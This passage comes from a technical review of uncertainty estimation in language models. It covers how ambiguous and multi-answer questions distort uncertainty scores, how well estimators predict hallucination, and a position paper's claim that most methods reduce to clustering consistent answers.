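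This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is calibrated, because the ratio depends only on the order of the answers. The result also may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the study included no models that reason at length before answering.

### Questions with several answers, or none

A low uncertainty score can also be misleading if the question is unclear. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions and had people check them. In each set, one question has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third replaces an essential detail with a vague phrase, so the model should ask what the user means.

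They tested 16 methods on five models, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table gives average prediction-rejection ratios. The "some ambiguous" column mixes ambiguous questions with questions that have one answer.

| Method | One answer | Several answers | Some ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
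| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density, which compares the meanings of samples on a continuous scale, does best when each question has one answer but does worse than sequence probability in the other three columns. On the full mixture, the best of the 16 methods reached 0.426, only 0.011 above sequence probability. A benchmark with only single-answer questions can therefore make sampling look more useful than it is.

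Questions with several valid answers make uncertainty look too high. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ valid answers, each has a probability of $1/N$ and an uncertainty of $\log N$. With ten valid answers, the uncertainty is 2.3, the same as for a guess with a 10% chance of being right. Samples also disagree even when all of them are correct. Clustered self-assessment would probably have the same weakness, because its multiple-choice question splits the probability among the valid answers.

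Ambiguous questions make uncertainty look too low. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered confidently, often giving the same answer in every sample. The study counts all these answers as errors, which is strict because the user may have meant the interpretation the model chose. The low uncertainty may be accurate for that interpretation, but it doesn't reflect the chance that the model misunderstood the question.

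### Does uncertainty reveal hallucination?

Companies and researchers often use uncertainty to detect hallucinations, which are statements not supported by the evidence the model should rely on. That evidence may be a document supplied with the question or knowledge from the model's training. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 estimators on four tasks: staying faithful to a document, answering short factual questions, writing long factual texts, and refusing questions about things that don't exist.

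The relationship varied widely and was often weak. For a given model, the ranking of estimators on one task was almost unrelated to the ranking on another, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.09 to 0.13, so only about 55% of pairs kept their order. Most estimators worked moderately well or better on short factual questions but carried little information about faithfulness to a document. One likely reason is that a model can output a true statement that it learned in training but that isn't in the document. Its high confidence is then justified, but the statement still counts as a hallucination.

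Sequence probability was again a strong baseline that needed little computation, although its rank among the methods varied by task. It ordered answers much as two more complex methods did, with correlations of at least 0.78. Methods that measure how far an answer's internal features lie from those of the training data were among the worst, although DDU had worked well on unfamiliar images. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated text's features may look typical because the model itself produced the text.

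Length predicted hallucination here even though people, not ROUGE, had labelled the answers. For a Llama-2 model on the document task, the number of tokens had the highest AUROC of any score, at 0.75. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. This may be partly because the label marks a whole response as hallucinated if any part of it is. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an unsupported claim, a three-sentence response would have a 27% chance of containing at least one, and an 18-sentence response an 85% chance. Among responses of similar length, the AUROC of length fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

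The three models were small and dated from 2023, because the document dataset has human labels only for older models' responses. The finding that no estimator works everywhere may hold for other models, but the estimators' rankings may change.

### Are these methods just clustering?

Any method based on agreement between a model's answers fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. In May 2026, *Position*, which also criticised heavy tuning, used this failure to argue that most uncertainty methods for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering. They measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other without checking whether they are correct.

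The description clearly fits semantic entropy, which groups answers explicitly. It also fits EigV, which builds a network of similarities between $m$ sampled answers and computes

$$U=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k),$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian matrix. If the answers form three groups, identical in meaning within each group and unrelated between groups, $U$ is exactly 3. EigV is therefore a smooth count of the number of meanings.

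The case for P(True) is weaker. *Position* shows that a model's activations form separate groups for high and low values of P(True). But P(True) is computed from those activations, so some separation is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the groups are unrelated to truth. Dakhmouche and colleagues' probes predicted correctness well from activations during a similar self-check.

*Position* exempts token entropy, ensembles and probes trained on labels from its argument. It dismisses token-level methods as poor for free text, but Goloburda and colleagues found token entropy and semantic entropy nearly equal on questions with one answer.

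The paper also reports that semantic entropy, EigV and P(True) disagree about which questions are most uncertain. For each pair of methods, it divides the number of questions in both top 10% lists by the number in at least one, and finds values between 0.08 and 0.22. Two random selections would give about 0.05. The low overlap supports the complaint that the scores are not interchangeable, but fits less well with the claim that the methods all do essentially the same thing.

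*Position* answers several objections:

- Some would say that uncertainty should describe a model's beliefs, even false ones. The paper accepts this for research but replies that a user needs a warning about false answers, and that AUROC already tests for correctness.
- High AUROCs suggest that consistency is a good enough guide to truth. The paper replies that easy cases dominate the average and hide confident errors.
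- Larger models may become better calibrated without special methods. The paper replies that training on human preferences can make a model sound more certain than it should.
- Open-ended writing may have no single correct answer. The paper replies that individual claims, such as a drug dose or a legal citation, can still be checked.

Consistency can still be useful, although the reply about averages is persuasive as a warning. Cao and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.9, which means that a reviewer can use the score to find many of the errors, even if it misses the most confident ones.

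To expose those errors, *Position* proposes allowing false alarms on only a very small, fixed share of correct answers, such as 0.1%, and measuring how many wrong answers the method still catches. This requires much larger test sets than many current studies use. With 500 correct answers, a 0.1% limit allows no false alarms, so a single unusual correct answer could decide the result.
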